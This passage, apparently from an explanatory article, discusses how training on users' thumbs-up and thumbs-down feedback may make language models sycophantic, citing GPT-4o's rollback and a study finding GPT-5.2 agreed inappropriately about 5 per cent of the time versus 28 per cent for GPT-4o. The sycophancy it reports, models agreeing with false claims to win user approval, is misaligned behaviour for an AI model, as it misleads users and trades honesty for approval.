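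No published experiment has trained otherwise identical models with different amounts of real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, then tested how often each one agrees with false claims. Such an experiment would show how much harm a given weight on that data does. Meta varied the weight on heart reactions, but it measured helpfulness and safety rather than agreement with false claims.

OpenAI still seems interested in user feedback. More than seven months after the rollback, The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had referred in a memo to user signals like those behind GPT-4o's popularity. OpenAI's later models do appear less sycophantic, though. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested models without a user profile, GPT-5.2 agreed inappropriately about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-4o. The improvement could come from the new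 launch tests, a smaller weight on user feedback or some unrelated change in training.
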